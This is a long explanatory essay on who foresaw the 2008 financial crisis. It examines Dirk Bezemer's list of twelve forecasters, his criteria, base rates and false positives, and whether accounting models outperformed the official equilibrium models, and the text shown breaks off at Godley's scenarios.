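# Who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis? The disputes over credit, and what they imply for AI risk warnings

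## What happened in 2008, and what was there to foresee?

The 2008 financial crisis was the worst breakdown of the financial system since the Great Depression. It started in the American housing market, spread to the banks and other firms that had lent against houses, and led to a recession in which millions of people lost their jobs. About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported. Most governments and central banks did not see the crisis coming. Afterwards a fair number of economists, investors and commentators said that they had, and several people drew up differing lists of who deserved credit. The best known comes from a 2009 study by the economist Dirk Bezemer, who named twelve analysts.

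People who claim credit for foreseeing the crisis usually go on to argue for their school of economics or their way of investing, as the economist and blogger Noah Smith noted in *What does it mean to have "predicted the crisis"?* (2013). A reputation for having been right also helps people get a hearing later. The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, advertised a lecture on the economist Steve Keen's models partly by saying that he had warned of the crisis from December 2005 onward.

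### From the housing boom to the recession

According to John Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* (2013), average American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, the sharpest increase in the country's recorded history. Households paid the higher prices with borrowed money, and their mortgage debt grew from 61% of GDP in 1998 to 97% in 2006. A good part of the economy came to depend on the boom, with housing-related businesses supplying roughly 40% of net new private jobs between 2001 and 2005.

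Some of the new borrowers would have struggled to get a mortgage a decade earlier. A subprime mortgage is a high-risk home loan, typically to someone with a weak credit history or little money to put down. American lenders issued $1.5 trillion of them between 2000 and 2006, according to *Subprime Mortgage Industry Begins to Collapse* (Sherwood, 2022). Many lenders pooled these loans and sold investors securities that paid out of the borrowers' repayments. *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Duca, 2013) explains why this looked safe for so long. While house prices were rising, a borrower who fell behind could sell the house at a gain and repay the loan, or borrow more against its higher value, so investors escaped losses. The good loss record was therefore a product of the boom. An analyst who checked it in 2005 would have found it reassuring, even though it depended on prices continuing to rise.

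The Case-Shiller national index, which compares successive sales of the same houses, peaked in July 2006 and had fallen 27.4% by February 2012, as S&P Dow Jones Indices (2016) reported. Across 20 large metropolitan areas, the fall reached 35.1%. A government index that Weinberg uses peaked later, at the start of 2007, and fell by a little over a fifth. The size of the fall in house prices therefore depends on the choice of index, and a forecast of a 30% fall would look nearly right on the national Case-Shiller index but some way off on the government one.

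Once house prices were falling, borrowers in trouble could no longer avoid default by selling or refinancing. New Century, a leading subprime lender, went bankrupt in April 2007. Investors stopped funding subprime loans and lenders stopped making them. This left fewer home buyers, and prices fell further.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds because it could no longer put a fair value on the assets in them. *Looking Back* (2017), by the finance commentators at Money and Banking, describes this as the day the crisis began in earnest. Banks had placed more than $400 billion of mortgage-related assets in separate vehicles off their own books, and these vehicles relied on short-term loans that investors had to keep renewing. Investors now refused to renew them, because they knew that some of the securities were bad and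 had no quick or cheap way to find out which. The economist Gary Gorton compares this to people giving up hamburger altogether after news that part of the supply contains E. coli, because most of them cannot test meat at home. Banks also became wary of each other. The extra interest they charged one another for three-month loans jumped on 9 August and did not return to its old range until 2009.

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and JPMorgan Chase took it over with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Late in the summer the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that bought and insured mortgages. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with over $600 billion of liabilities. stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* calls this the largest bankruptcy in history.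 The next day the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the insurer AIG. Credit markets seized up and the stock market plunged.

By then the American economy had been in recession for nine months, though nobody could be sure of it. The committee of economists that dates US recessions put the start at December 2007, but announced this only a year later, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008). The main GDP estimates available to the committee showed output rising slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2008. Someone who had forecast a recession by the end of 2007 was right, but must have looked wrong for most of the following year. GDP fell by 4.3% from peak to trough over eighteen months, in what was until then the longest and deepest American recession since the Second World War. Unemployment rose from under 5% to 10%.

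### Three events under one name

"The crisis" may mean any of three events: the fall in US house prices from 2006, the financial panic of 2007–2008, or the recession that began in December 2007. Smith makes a similar distinction, with somewhat later dates for the panic and the recession, and points out that predicting one is not the same as predicting the others. Falling house prices caused the losses that set off the panic, and both then damaged the wider economy, because builders built less, households felt poorer and spent less, and firms found it harder to raise money. A forecaster could foresee one of these events without seeing that it would lead to the next.

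Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, recalled in a 2015 interview that officials thought a fall in house prices "quite possible" and knew about the trouble in subprime lending. He said they did not anticipate a run on the whole financial system, with lenders all pulling their money out at once, as depositors did in the 1930s. Smith quotes the interview in Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?* Bernanke's account came years later and is convenient for him, but it fits the inquiry commission's finding that officials had debated whether there was a housing bubble but had not recognised that its bursting could threaten the entire financial system. In the summer of 2007, Bernanke was still assuring the public that the subprime turmoil would be contained.

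The economist Barkley Rosser saw the panic coming and missed the scale of the recession. In July 2008 Rosser wrote that world financial markets were in a "period of financial distress", the slow decline that in most historical bubbles comes before a hard crash, and that the crash would probably come soon. It came in September. Rosser admits, in EconoSpeak's *Who Predicted The Crisis* (2013), to having nowhere forecast how deep the recession would be or how long the recovery would take. (Rosser had also spotted the housing bubble. It is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen this particular panic without some view on housing.)

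A forecaster could also miss the first two events and still predict the third. Smith cites the economist Marco Del Negro and colleagues, who claim to have predicted the deep recession and long stagnation after seeing house prices fall and the financial industry collapse. Predicting the recession was still difficult at that point. In Noahpinion's *DSGE + financial frictions = macro that works?* (2013), Smith reproduces work by Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters showing that standard forecasting models missed the big recession even after the panic.

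Sorting real forecasters into these categories takes some care. Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, identified the housing bubble in 2002, which everyone in the dispute seems to accept. Smith also remembers reading Baker on bank failures in 2002 and 2003. Rosser credits Baker with foreseeing the bubble and the recession, but not necessarily the wider financial collapse. Smith and Rosser both admire Baker and wrote within days of each other, yet they give different accounts of what he foresaw. Smith concedes that settling the question would require a systematic check of the old writings.

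Whether anyone could have foreseen the panic is itself disputed. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary in 2008, has called such crises "unpredictable in terms of cause or timing or the severity when they hit". The World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* rejects this. It points out that well before Lehman failed, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was projecting losses of hundreds of billions of dollars for American banks, and that a panic becomes much more likely when heavily indebted banks face losses on that scale.

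A calculation described in Money and Banking gives them some support. Researchers at New York University estimate how much capital each financial firm would lack if the stock market fell steeply. On their figures for the end of July 2007, only 20 of 93 large American firms had any shortfall, and ten of those accounted for 88% of the total. Over the next eighteen months, nine of those ten closed, were absorbed by other firms, or needed the government to take them over or put in capital. So the weak firms were identifiable in principle. But the public had no such measure in 2007, and people who choose a measure after a crisis already know what it needed to detect.

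### The ways a prediction can be right or wrong

Paulson lists cause, timing and severity, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Smith gives a fuller breakdown, in which a forecaster can be right or wrong about an event's date, size, duration and particular character, including its cause. Smith also asks how confident the forecaster was and how far in advance the forecast came.

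A survey of world property markets from May 2003, carried by the blog Housing Affordability (2003), correctly predicted a large fall in American house prices when many property analysts were scoffing at the idea, but it got the timing wrong and underestimated the size. It concluded that housing bubbles in several countries, including America and Australia, were likely to burst "within the next year or so". Prices after inflation would then fall by 15–20% in America, and by 30% or more elsewhere, over "the next few years". American prices instead rose for another three years. The national index then fell 27.4% before inflation, and further in real terms, over five and a half years, which is longer than "the next few years" suggests. In Australia, Smith observed ten years after the survey, prices had still not collapsed.

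A forecast's explanation of the cause should be judged separately from its numbers. Two people might both have forecast a 25% fall in house prices, one expecting mass unemployment to force owners to sell and the other expecting the supply of subprime loans to dry up. Both would have been right about the size of the fall, but only the second would have understood why prices fell.

After an event, it is easy to overstate how confident a forecaster was. Smith distinguishes four claims that listeners tend to confuse: that an event is conceivable, that the risk of it has increased, that the risk is high, and that it will happen. Only someone who made the last claim took much risk of being proved wrong.

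An early warning leaves more time to act, but it can come so early that acting on it does harm. The Case-Shiller index of US house prices stood at 100 in January 2000 and at 134 at the bottom of the slump in 2012. A family that put off buying in January 2000 because of a predicted crash would never have seen nominal prices fall back to their level that month. Measuring lead time also requires a starting date for the crisis, which the economist Andrew Lo found to be unclear when he reviewed 21 books on the subject. It could be the housing peak in mid-2006, the credit squeeze of late 2007 or the failure of Lehman in September 2008. A warning from January 2008 came after the first two but eight months before the third.

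### Forecasts, warnings and base rates

A forecast states that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a stated time. The 2003 survey contained one, if "the next year or so" is precise enough to count. For America it was a false positive, meaning that the predicted crash did not come in the period named. It is still a false positive even though a crash came later, but the later crash makes people more forgiving of the error.

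A warning is a statement that a danger exists, with or without a date or a probability. One commentator argued in a Project Syndicate column that if buyers pay high prices because they expect prices to keep rising fast, the market is unstable and the bubble "will eventually burst". No single year of rising prices could prove this wrong. The warning may still have been useful, because readers could learn from it what to look for.

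A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met. In August 2008 the Federal Reserve expected the economy to slow only slightly if house prices continued to fall. Prices did continue to fall, and the forecast was badly wrong.

The base rate, which is how often such an event happens in an ordinary period, helps us judge how impressive a correct forecast is. The IMF counted 20 house price busts, defined as falls of more than 14%, in 14 countries between 1970 and the third quarter of 2002, according to *IMF warns that house boom may bust* (The Irish Times, 2003). That is about one bust per country every 23 years, so a forecaster who predicted every January that a bust would begin that year would have been right less than one time in twenty. The odds were much higher after a boom, since 40% of housing booms ended in a bust, according to a summary of the IMF study in Builder's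 *Bubble Redux*. So someone who knew only that American housing was booming, and nothing about subprime loans, had a fair chance of being right about a bust.

Financial crises show a similar pattern. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) used data on crises around the world since the Second World War. In normal times, a country had roughly a 7% chance of entering a financial crisis within three years. After three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, such as house prices, the chance was about 40%. We can use these figures to judge the forecasters, although the forecasters themselves didn't have them before 2008. Anyone worried by the American credit boom in 2006 had good reason to be, but being certain of a crisis required other evidence, because about 60% of the time the same signs led to no crisis within three years.

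## Whom did Dirk Bezemer credit, and how were they chosen?

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Luis Garicano, a professor there, answered that at every stage someone was relying on somebody else. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, thought the question's premise was wrong, because some people had noticed. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) named twelve of them and argued that they all looked at the economy as a set of accounts.

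Bezemer's title echoes a claim he quotes from three senior figures. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary then at Citigroup, said in March 2008 that few people, if any, had anticipated such a meltdown in the credit markets. In December Glenn Stevens, the head of Australia's central bank, said he knew of nobody who had predicted "this course of events". In April 2009 Nout Wellink, the chair of the international committee that writes banking rules, said that no one had foreseen "the volume of the current avalanche".

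These claims are hard to refute with forecasts of an ordinary recession, because Rubin was talking about credit markets, Stevens about the whole course of events up to late 2008, and Wellink about the size of the disaster. Forecasts of a recession led by housing were public by December 2006, when *USA Today* reported that "a handful" of economists expected one the following year, though most did not.

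Bezemer's evidence that officials were surprised is stronger. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in February 2005 that he did not expect a collapsing housing bubble. The IMF wrote in 2006 that it saw little evidence that a fall in house prices would lead to a systemic crisis. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009), a letter sent to the Queen on behalf of the British Academy in the summer of 2009, also states that many people foresaw the crisis. It summarizes a meeting held the day after the date on Bezemer's paper.

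### The search and the four criteria

Bezemer describes "an extensive search of the relevant literature" but names no databases or search terms, and does not say how many candidates failed. Nobody could repeat the search to see whether it turned up the same people. To get on the list, an analyst had to meet four criteria:

1. The analyst gave some account of the reasoning behind the prediction.
2. The analyst went beyond a fall in house prices and explained how it would lead to a recession.
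3. The analyst made the prediction personally and in public, so that nobody had to rely on another person's word for it.
4. The prediction had some timing attached to it.

The third criterion protects well against flattering memories. The second requires a prediction of the fall in house prices and the recession, but not of the financial panic between them. The fourth is loose, since "some timing" doesn't limit how many years ahead the date could be or how vaguely the analyst could state it.

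The criteria do not cover an analyst's record, so someone who predicted a crash every year for a decade and was right only the last time could qualify. They also leave out how confident analysts were and how large a recession they expected. The criteria do not mention accounting models, so an analyst could qualify with any kind of reasoning.

Bezemer thanks two of the twelve for help with the paper. Michael Hudson discussed it with him, and Jens Sørensen helped collect the Danish data. Hudson and Bezemer also co-wrote a paper on Latvia, published in 2010. These ties don't mean that either man failed the criteria. But if an author finds candidates partly through people he knows, he will tend to find people who think alike, and the study's main finding is that the twelve thought alike.

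### The twelve

Eight of the twelve wrote mainly about the United States, two worked in Denmark, and one each wrote about Britain and Australia. These are the main forecasts that Bezemer credits to them:

| Analyst | Role | Country | Date | Forecast in short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker | Co-director of a Washington think tank | US | November 2006 | Weak housing will probably cause a recession in 2007, with GDP down 0.7% and 1.2 million jobs lost |
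| Wynne Godley | Scholar at the Levy Economics Institute | US | 2006 and April 2007 | Slower growth in household debt will bring a long spell of weak growth before 2010, with unemployment rising |
| Fred Harrison | Economic commentator | UK | 2005 | The property market will turn in late 2007 or early 2008, and only a slump or recession will make prices affordable again |
| Michael Hudson | Professor, University of Missouri | US | April 2006 | Debt payments will shrink the economy and lead to stagnation like Japan's, or worse |
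| Eric Janszen | Investor and founder of the iTulip website | US | 2006 and December 2007 | A recession will come "within years", and a long fall in share prices will probably start in 2008 |
| Steve Keen | Associate professor, University of Western Sydney | Australia | December 2006 | Recession will come long before the country manages to reduce its debt, and may have begun |
| Jakob Brøchner Madsen | Professor, University of Copenhagen | Denmark | 2003–2005 | House and share prices are far too high, and the worst recession since the Second World War is coming |
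| Jens Kjaer Sørensen | Graduate student, University of Copenhagen | Denmark | 2006 | The end of an international housing bubble will hit the world economy hard and may cause a recession |
| Kurt Richebächer | Consultant and newsletter writer | US | 2001 and 2006 | The housing bubble will burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a long, deep recession |
| Nouriel Roubini | Professor, New York University | US | 2005 and August 2006 | House prices after inflation will probably fall at least 30% in three years, and the slump is enough to cause a recession |
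| Peter Schiff | Stockbroker and commentator | US | 2006 and 2007 | A real financial crisis and an economic collapse are coming |
| Robert Shiller | Professor, Yale University | US | August 2006 | There is a significant risk of mortgage defaults, trouble in financial markets and possibly a recession |

Some entries are much more specific than others. Baker gave a year, a figure for GDP and a number of jobs, so anyone could check the forecast afterwards. Roubini gave a size and a period for the fall in house prices. Shiller warned of a "possible recession sooner than most of us expected", which would have been hard to call wrong if no recession had followed.

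Bezemer's paper also has small slips in its dates. The summary table dates Madsen's remark about "large bubbles" to 2005, but the appendix puts it in 2004. The table also gives 2005 for Harrison's forecast of a turn in late 2007 or early 2008, while the appendix attributes the forecast to an updated second edition of Harrison's 2005 book *Boom Bust*. A year either way matters little for Madsen, who was giving a general warning, but more for Harrison, whose claim to credit rests on having named the turning point well ahead.

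### The people left out

Bezemer names three people who failed the criteria. One of them, John Talbott, a former investment banker at Goldman Sachs, had written two books predicting a housing crash. Bezemer accepts that both books described the excessive lending and the bubble accurately. But Talbott failed the second criterion because he only hinted at the effects on the wider economy.

The other two failed because they gave no date. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2005 that deregulated financial markets gave people bad incentives and put the economy at risk. Claudio Borio, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, wrote in 2004 that as more assets became tradable, financial firms might be at least as likely as before to run short of funding, and perhaps more likely.

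Banks ran short of funding in August 2007, so Borio had described something close to the panic, which several of the twelve had not. Bezemer quotes the same passage from Borio elsewhere in the paper to support the accounting view. The distinction between dated and undated predictions is also sometimes unclear. Bezemer counted Richebächer's "foreseeable future" as timing, though it is hard to say which year would have proved it wrong.

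### Could they all have been lucky?

Bezemer anticipates the objection that the twelve were stopped clocks, forecasters who always predict the same thing and are sometimes right by chance. With enough bloggers and pundits guessing, someone will have predicted almost any event. Afterwards people repeat the correct guesses and forget the others.

Bezemer answers that people guess for all sorts of reasons, or for none, so lucky guessers should have little theory in common. If the people who were right share a theory, luck becomes a less plausible explanation. He finds four shared concerns among the twelve. They distinguished financial wealth from real assets such as factories. They watched the credit that pays for both, and the debt that builds up as financial wealth grows. They also asked how finance and the rest of the economy are linked in the accounts. Keen, for example, noted that Australian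 debt had reached 147% of GDP and would pass 160% by the end of 2007. Baker argued that Americans were basing their spending on rising house values and would soon have to stop.

This answer makes independent lucky guesses a less likely explanation, because twelve people guessing independently would probably not all have talked about debt. It works much less well against the possibility that they belonged to a school of thought whose members expect a debt crisis most of the time, and who would all be right together when one finally came. To rule this out, one would need to know how often people with the same theory had predicted crises that never came, and how many of them predicted nothing in 2006, but Bezemer collected only predictions that he judged correct.

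The criteria probably also created some of the agreement, because an analyst who has to explain how falling house prices will cause a recession can hardly avoid discussing household wealth and debt.

The twelve also differed in how they reasoned. Bezemer credits Godley, Hudson and Keen with explicit accounting models. Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the Austrian School of economics, which holds that lasting growth comes from saving and production. Harrison relied on a regular 18-year property cycle found in two centuries of British data. Shiller wrote about how enthusiasm spreads among investors.

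### How an accounting model works

An accounting model, or flow-of-funds model, tracks each sector's income, spending, lending and debt so that all the accounts balance. It starts from the fact that every payment by one person is a receipt for another. Godley turned this into a large table, or matrix, in 1999. *Modelos contables y comprensión de la crisis financiera* (Bezemer 2012), the Spanish translation of a later article on the subject, reprints the matrix in full.

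The columns stand for households, firms, banks and the government. Firms and banks have two columns each, one for everyday income and costs and one for changes in what they own and owe. Each row is a type of transaction, such as consumption, wages, taxes, interest or new loans. A plus sign means money comes into a sector, and a minus sign means money goes out. When households buy goods, the amount appears with a minus sign under households and a plus sign under firms.

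Every row sums to zero because each payment has a payer and a receiver. Every column sums to zero because a sector that spends more than its income must cover the difference by borrowing, selling assets or running down its cash, while one that spends less must put the difference somewhere, even if only in the bank. Bezemer calls this quadruple entry in his lecture slides *Are Stock-Flow Consistent Models The Next Paradigm?* (2011), meaning that any transaction changes at least two entries for one sector and two for another.

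A simple invented economy illustrates the consequences. It has households, firms and banks, but no government, foreign trade or interest on loans. Households earn 90 a year and spend 100, borrowing the other 10. Firms take in 100, pay out 90 in wages and dividends, and put the remaining 10 in the bank.

| Transaction | Households | Firms | Banks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
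| Wages and dividends | +90 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| New loans | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| New deposits | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this continues, spending and income stay level and the economy looks calm, but household debt grows by 10 a year. Starting with no debt, households will owe a full year's income after nine years. Their debt cannot grow forever on a fixed income, but the table does not show when it will stop growing.

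Now suppose households borrow 8 one year instead of 10. Nobody defaults, no bank fails and total debt still rises. Households still earn 90, so they spend 98. Firms sell 98, pay out 90 and have only 8 left to put in the bank. So far this is just arithmetic, because in an economy with no other sectors firms can save only as much as households borrow.

Later spending depends on how firms react. Suppose they always pay out nine-tenths of the previous year's sales, as they did while sales stood at 100. The following year they pay out 88.2, and households add 8 of new borrowing and spend 96.2. The year after that, households earn about 86.6 and spend about 94.6. If they keep borrowing 8 a year, their income eventually settles at 72 and their spending at 80, so a fall of 2 in yearly borrowing ends up cutting yearly spending by 20.

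The figure of 20 depends on the rule about what firms pay out. If firms had held their payments at 90, spending would have stayed at 98. A government could also have prevented the slide by borrowing 2 a year and spending it. But the example shows how an economy that depends on rising debt can shrink while debt is still rising. Godley and the economist Gennaro Zezza followed this logic in their 2006 forecast. They argued that even a small slowdown in the growth of American household debt would lead to a "growth recession", a period in which the economy grows too slowly to keep unemployment from rising.

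With a government and foreign trade included, the accounts have to satisfy this equation:

private saving − private investment = government deficit − current account deficit

The current account deficit is roughly the amount by which a country's payments to foreigners for goods, services and income exceed its receipts from them. If the government runs a surplus of 2% of GDP (a deficit of −2%) and the current account deficit is 4% of GDP, the right-hand side is −6%. Households and firms together are then spending 6% of GDP more than they earn.

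The figures are invented, but the United States was in a similar position in 2000, when Godley and Randall Wray published *Is Goldilocks Doomed?* (People called the economy "Goldilocks" because it seemed neither too hot nor too cold.) They concluded that growth depended on households and firms borrowing more and more, and would falter once that borrowing slowed. The rest of Bezemer's account explains how such borrowing can last for years. Banks lend more than firms and households need for production and ordinary spending, and the extra money goes into houses and shares. As their prices rise, the owners can borrow more against them, which pushes prices up again. Meanwhile a growing share of income goes on servicing debt. The boom ends when investors realise that borrowers are near the limit of what they can pay.

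Bezemer claims that such a model can lead to "a sure prediction" that the trend will reverse, though what sets off the reversal, and when, "will be less clear". An accounting identity alone would therefore fail Bezemer's fourth criterion. To put a date on the recession, Godley had to add assumptions about how much longer households would keep borrowing.

### The models that official forecasters used

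Official forecasters mostly used equilibrium models, in which the economy returns to balance after a shock. Bezemer's main American example was a commercial one, the Washington University Macro Model, which the firm Macroeconomic Advisers sold to clients. The firm had close ties to the Federal Reserve, and one of its founders had sat on the Fed's board.

The model had about 600 variables and 410 equations, far more than the 60 or so in Godley's. It covered wages, employment, investment and prices in detail but had no explicit financial sector. Its only financial variables were the money supply and interest rates, and other parts of the economy fully determined both. The model did not include mortgage debt, so it could not simulate a crisis caused by too much of it.

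In September 2007 the firm's chairman, Joel Prakken, told Reuters that the probability of a recession was below 50%. The recession began three months later. Bezemer suggests that the missing financial sector perhaps explains the misjudgement. But a recession can still be quite likely at a probability below 50%, so this one outcome cannot show that the estimate was wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, made a more definite forecast. In the spring of 2007 its central forecast was a "soft landing" for the United States.

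Official forecasts for the Netherlands show how badly these models performed once the crisis had started. Within six months, the consensus forecast for Dutch growth in 2009 fell from +1.2% to −3.5%. Bezemer remarks that the forecasters "were constantly catching up with reality".

Equilibrium models did include some finance. The OECD's model included share prices in its equation for American demand and land prices in its equation for Japanese demand. Bezemer mentions both, but treats them as temporary fixes. Accounting models had weaknesses too. In the 2011 lecture slides, Bezemer lists the difficulty of estimating them from real data and the question of what they assume about people's behaviour. The accounts show that somebody must be borrowing, but not why people borrow or what would make them stop.

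### What changed in the later versions

In September 2009 Bezemer made his argument in the *Financial Times*, in an article titled *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*. The article names only three of the twelve, Richebächer, Godley and Hudson, and does not mention the criteria. It also makes stronger claims than the study. Bezemer writes that official models missed the crisis "by design", while accounting models let their users foresee "when a breaking point will be reached". In the June paper he had conceded that the timing was unclear.

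Later that month, Bezemer (2009) was more careful in *No one saw this coming*, a column on the economics website VoxEU. He counted "at least a dozen" analysts, admitted "a diversity of approaches" among them, and called accounting "one important strand".

The version published in an academic journal, Bezemer's *Understanding financial crisis through accounting models* (2010), changed most. It omits the table of twelve and the four criteria. The Spanish translation of the full text discusses four people at length, Godley, Baker, Hudson and Keen. Bezemer places all four in or near post-Keynesian economics, a school that builds on John Maynard Keynes and stresses uncertainty, money and debt. A footnote lists other economists who predicted the crisis, including Schiff, Richebächer, Shiller and Roubini from the original list. Harrison, Janszen, Madsen and Sørensen are no longer listed. The footnote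 adds Borio, whom Bezemer had excluded in 2009 for giving no date, and a colleague, William White. Bezemer does not explain the change.

*The Credit Crisis and Recession as a Paradigm Test* (Bezemer 2011) also examines "twelve economists who warned of the crisis", and lists another belief they shared, that people do not calculate perfectly. Bezemer's book chapter from the same year, *Who Predicted the Crisis and What Can We Learn from Them?*, cites work by Baker, Godley, Hudson and Keen, the four economists the 2010 article focuses on.

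In the 2010 article, Bezemer also gives up part of his argument against luck. In 2009 he had relied on a common theory to separate insight from guesswork. A year later he writes that the economists' shared concerns do not mean that one unifying paradigm led them to their predictions. Instead, he says they had all distanced themselves in writing from neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach, and that he knows of nobody who predicted the crisis from within it. This is a weaker connection, because Austrians and post-Keynesians reject the mainstream for different reasons, and a group of lucky guessers could easily have all rejected it too.

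## Does Bezemer's study show that accounting models foresaw the crisis?

Bezemer calls the crisis a "natural experiment" in the validity of economic models, one that the accounting models passed and the equilibrium models failed. But he didn't choose the two groups in the same way, as a fair experiment would require. He searched for people who had been right to represent the accounting models, and used the official forecasters to represent the equilibrium models, regardless of how they had done. If he had searched for equilibrium modellers who had been right, and compared them with what most users of accounting models were saying in 2006, he might have found the opposite.

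### The people Bezemer did not count

Bezemer did not count how many users of accounting models stayed silent in 2006, or how many users of other models gave warning.

He also did not count false positives, although he criticises equilibrium models for false negatives, meaning that their users ruled out a crisis that was only months away. Without that count, the twelve correct warnings do not show how much a warning should raise the estimated chance of a crisis. Take the 7% chance that a country in normal times will enter a financial crisis within three years, and suppose that 80% of a school's members warn before a real crisis. If 70% of them also warn when no crisis is coming, a warning from one of them raises the estimated chance from 7% to only about 8%. If just 10% do, it raises the estimate to about 38%.

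Bezemer's appendix describes some earlier predictions by the twelve, but mostly ones that came true. Harrison forecast the recession of 1992 in a 1983 book, and Janszen, Richebächer and Shiller all warned about technology shares before they crashed in 2000. Anyone who wanted to know how often these people had been wrong would have to read their old newsletters and interviews.

Some people who had the accounts in front of them gave no warning. The Federal Reserve itself compiles the flow-of-funds data from which both Godley and Baker worked, and its chairman expected the subprime trouble to be contained. (Bezemer could fairly reply that owning the data is different from building forecasts on it.)

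Some models that were not accounting models also predicted a recession. *2007 Economic Predictions* (Calculated Risk, 2007) quotes the December 2006 outlook of Edward Leamer, of the forecasting group at UCLA's business school: "The models say 'recession'; the mind says 'no way.'" Leamer overruled the models because he thought two ingredients of a recession were missing, heavy job losses and a credit crunch. The credit crunch arrived eight months later. The models were right, but a study that judges models by what their users announced would count this as a failure of the models.

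Calculated Risk, a blog about housing and the economy, relied on the rule of thumb that a recession usually follows when sales of new homes fall by about 20% in a year. The one exception in data going back to 1963 came in the mid-1960s, when spending on the Vietnam War kept the economy growing. *On Turning Bearish* (Calculated Risk, 2007) put the odds of a recession that year above 50%, though it still gave a soft landing a good chance. The recession began in December 2007.

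The blog seems to meet all four of Bezemer's criteria, since it gave reasons, linked housing to a recession, and named a year in public, but it is not on his list. Bezemer says in a footnote that rules of thumb work well in stable times but not around points of radical change. The blog's rule of thumb worked at such a point, although a single success doesn't prove much about rules of thumb either.

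### What the twelve used

Bezemer gives uneven evidence for the three explicit accounting models, those of Godley, Hudson and Keen. He reproduces Godley's full matrix, but only a diagram of money flows from Hudson, which he credits to an article in *Harper's Magazine*. For Keen's model he cites a 2006 work that is listed in his references as an interview. He probably meant a technical paper that Keen published with a co-author that year.

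Keen gives an even lower count in *Predicting the ‘Global Financial Crisis’* (2013), where he writes that mathematical models guided only two of the twelve, Godley and himself. He marks everyone else, including Hudson, as having no model. Keen has an obvious interest in a shortlist of two that includes him, but he and Bezemer agree that at least nine of the twelve worked without an explicit accounting model.

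Besides Harrison's property cycle, Shiller's crowd psychology and Austrian economics, the nine used house-price data and reasoning about how a downturn spreads. Baker compared house prices with rents, incomes and population. House prices had risen by more than 50% after inflation since 1997, while rents had risen only slightly faster than inflation, so he concluded that houses were overvalued by close to a third. He then used conventional estimates of how much more people spend when their houses gain value. Roubini traced a downturn from house building to cars, then to manufacturing in general and finally to shops. Sørensen collected house prices going back to the 1920s and 1930s, and to the 1840s for the Netherlands, and argued that prices would return to their long-run trends.

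According to Bezemer, Janszen told subscribers in December 2007 that American shares would roughly follow the first year of the Japanese crash, when the Nikkei index lost 40%. On Bezemer's figures, the Dow Jones index fell 41% in a year, from 13,365 to 7,880. If Janszen did make this forecast, it is one of the most accurate in the paper, and it came from a historical analogy. But the only pieces by Janszen in Bezemer's references are from 2001 and 2009, so a reader cannot check the original wording there.

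The "accounting view" that Bezemer attributes to all these people is too broad to support a claim about a particular kind of model. They arguably shared it in the loose sense that they worried about debt and paper wealth, but that sense covers Baker's rent comparisons, Harrison's land cycle and Janszen's Japanese analogy. It would also cover many people who worried about debt for decades.

The twelve are also not clearly separate from the mainstream. Keen labels five of them (Baker, Madsen, Sørensen, Roubini and Shiller) neoclassical. Bezemer had found no neoclassical forecasters and placed Baker in or near the post-Keynesian school. These labels are a matter of judgement, but Keen and Bezemer are on the same side of the argument and still disagree about five of the twelve, so the list is poor evidence that either school is superior.

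### Baker's recession of 2007

Baker's forecast is the easiest to check because it contains so many numbers. *Recession Looms for the U.S. Economy in 2007* (Baker, 2006) predicted that output would fall 0.7% between the last quarter of 2006 and the last quarter of 2007, and that unemployment would be 6.3% by the end of that period.

Output grew by 2.0% in 2007, according to the official series in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*. This figure compares the whole of 2007 with the whole of 2006, which is not quite the comparison Baker made. The forecast was still wrong, because the economy was at its peak when Baker's period ended in December 2007, and unemployment was about 5%.

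Bezemer calls the prediction "only slightly premature", which is fair to Baker's main claim but generous to his numbers. Baker had also written that the recovery was likely to end in 2007, and it ended that December. He mistakenly expected the damage within the year because he thought households would soon run out of home equity to borrow against. Such borrowing had already fallen from an annual rate of $781 billion in the third quarter of 2005 to $389 billion in the second quarter of 2006, and Baker projected only $75 billion by the end of 2007. He expected consumption to fall by 1.2% as a result, but households kept spending for longer than he had predicted.

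The report also helps with the disagreement between Smith and Rosser over whether Baker foresaw the panic. Baker wrote that rising defaults would put "severe strains" on the parts of the financial industry that held a lot of mortgage debt. So he expected some lenders to get into trouble, but he did not describe a run on the financial system as a whole.

In a column that December, Baker (2006) complained that nobody holds economic forecasters accountable. None of the 50 forecasters in a well-known survey had predicted the 2001 recession, he wrote, and the same people would still be forecasting, and would miss the next one too. Baker's own forecast for output was wrong by nearly three percentage points, but he was much closer about the economy's direction than the majority, who expected growth to continue.

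### Godley's scenarios

Godley's forecast is the one on the list most likely to show what an accounting model adds, because he had the most developed model and his team used it to produce numbers before the recession. The main text is *The U.S. Economy*, which Godley wrote with Dimitri Papadimitriou and Gennaro Zezza for the Levy Economics Institute in April 2007.

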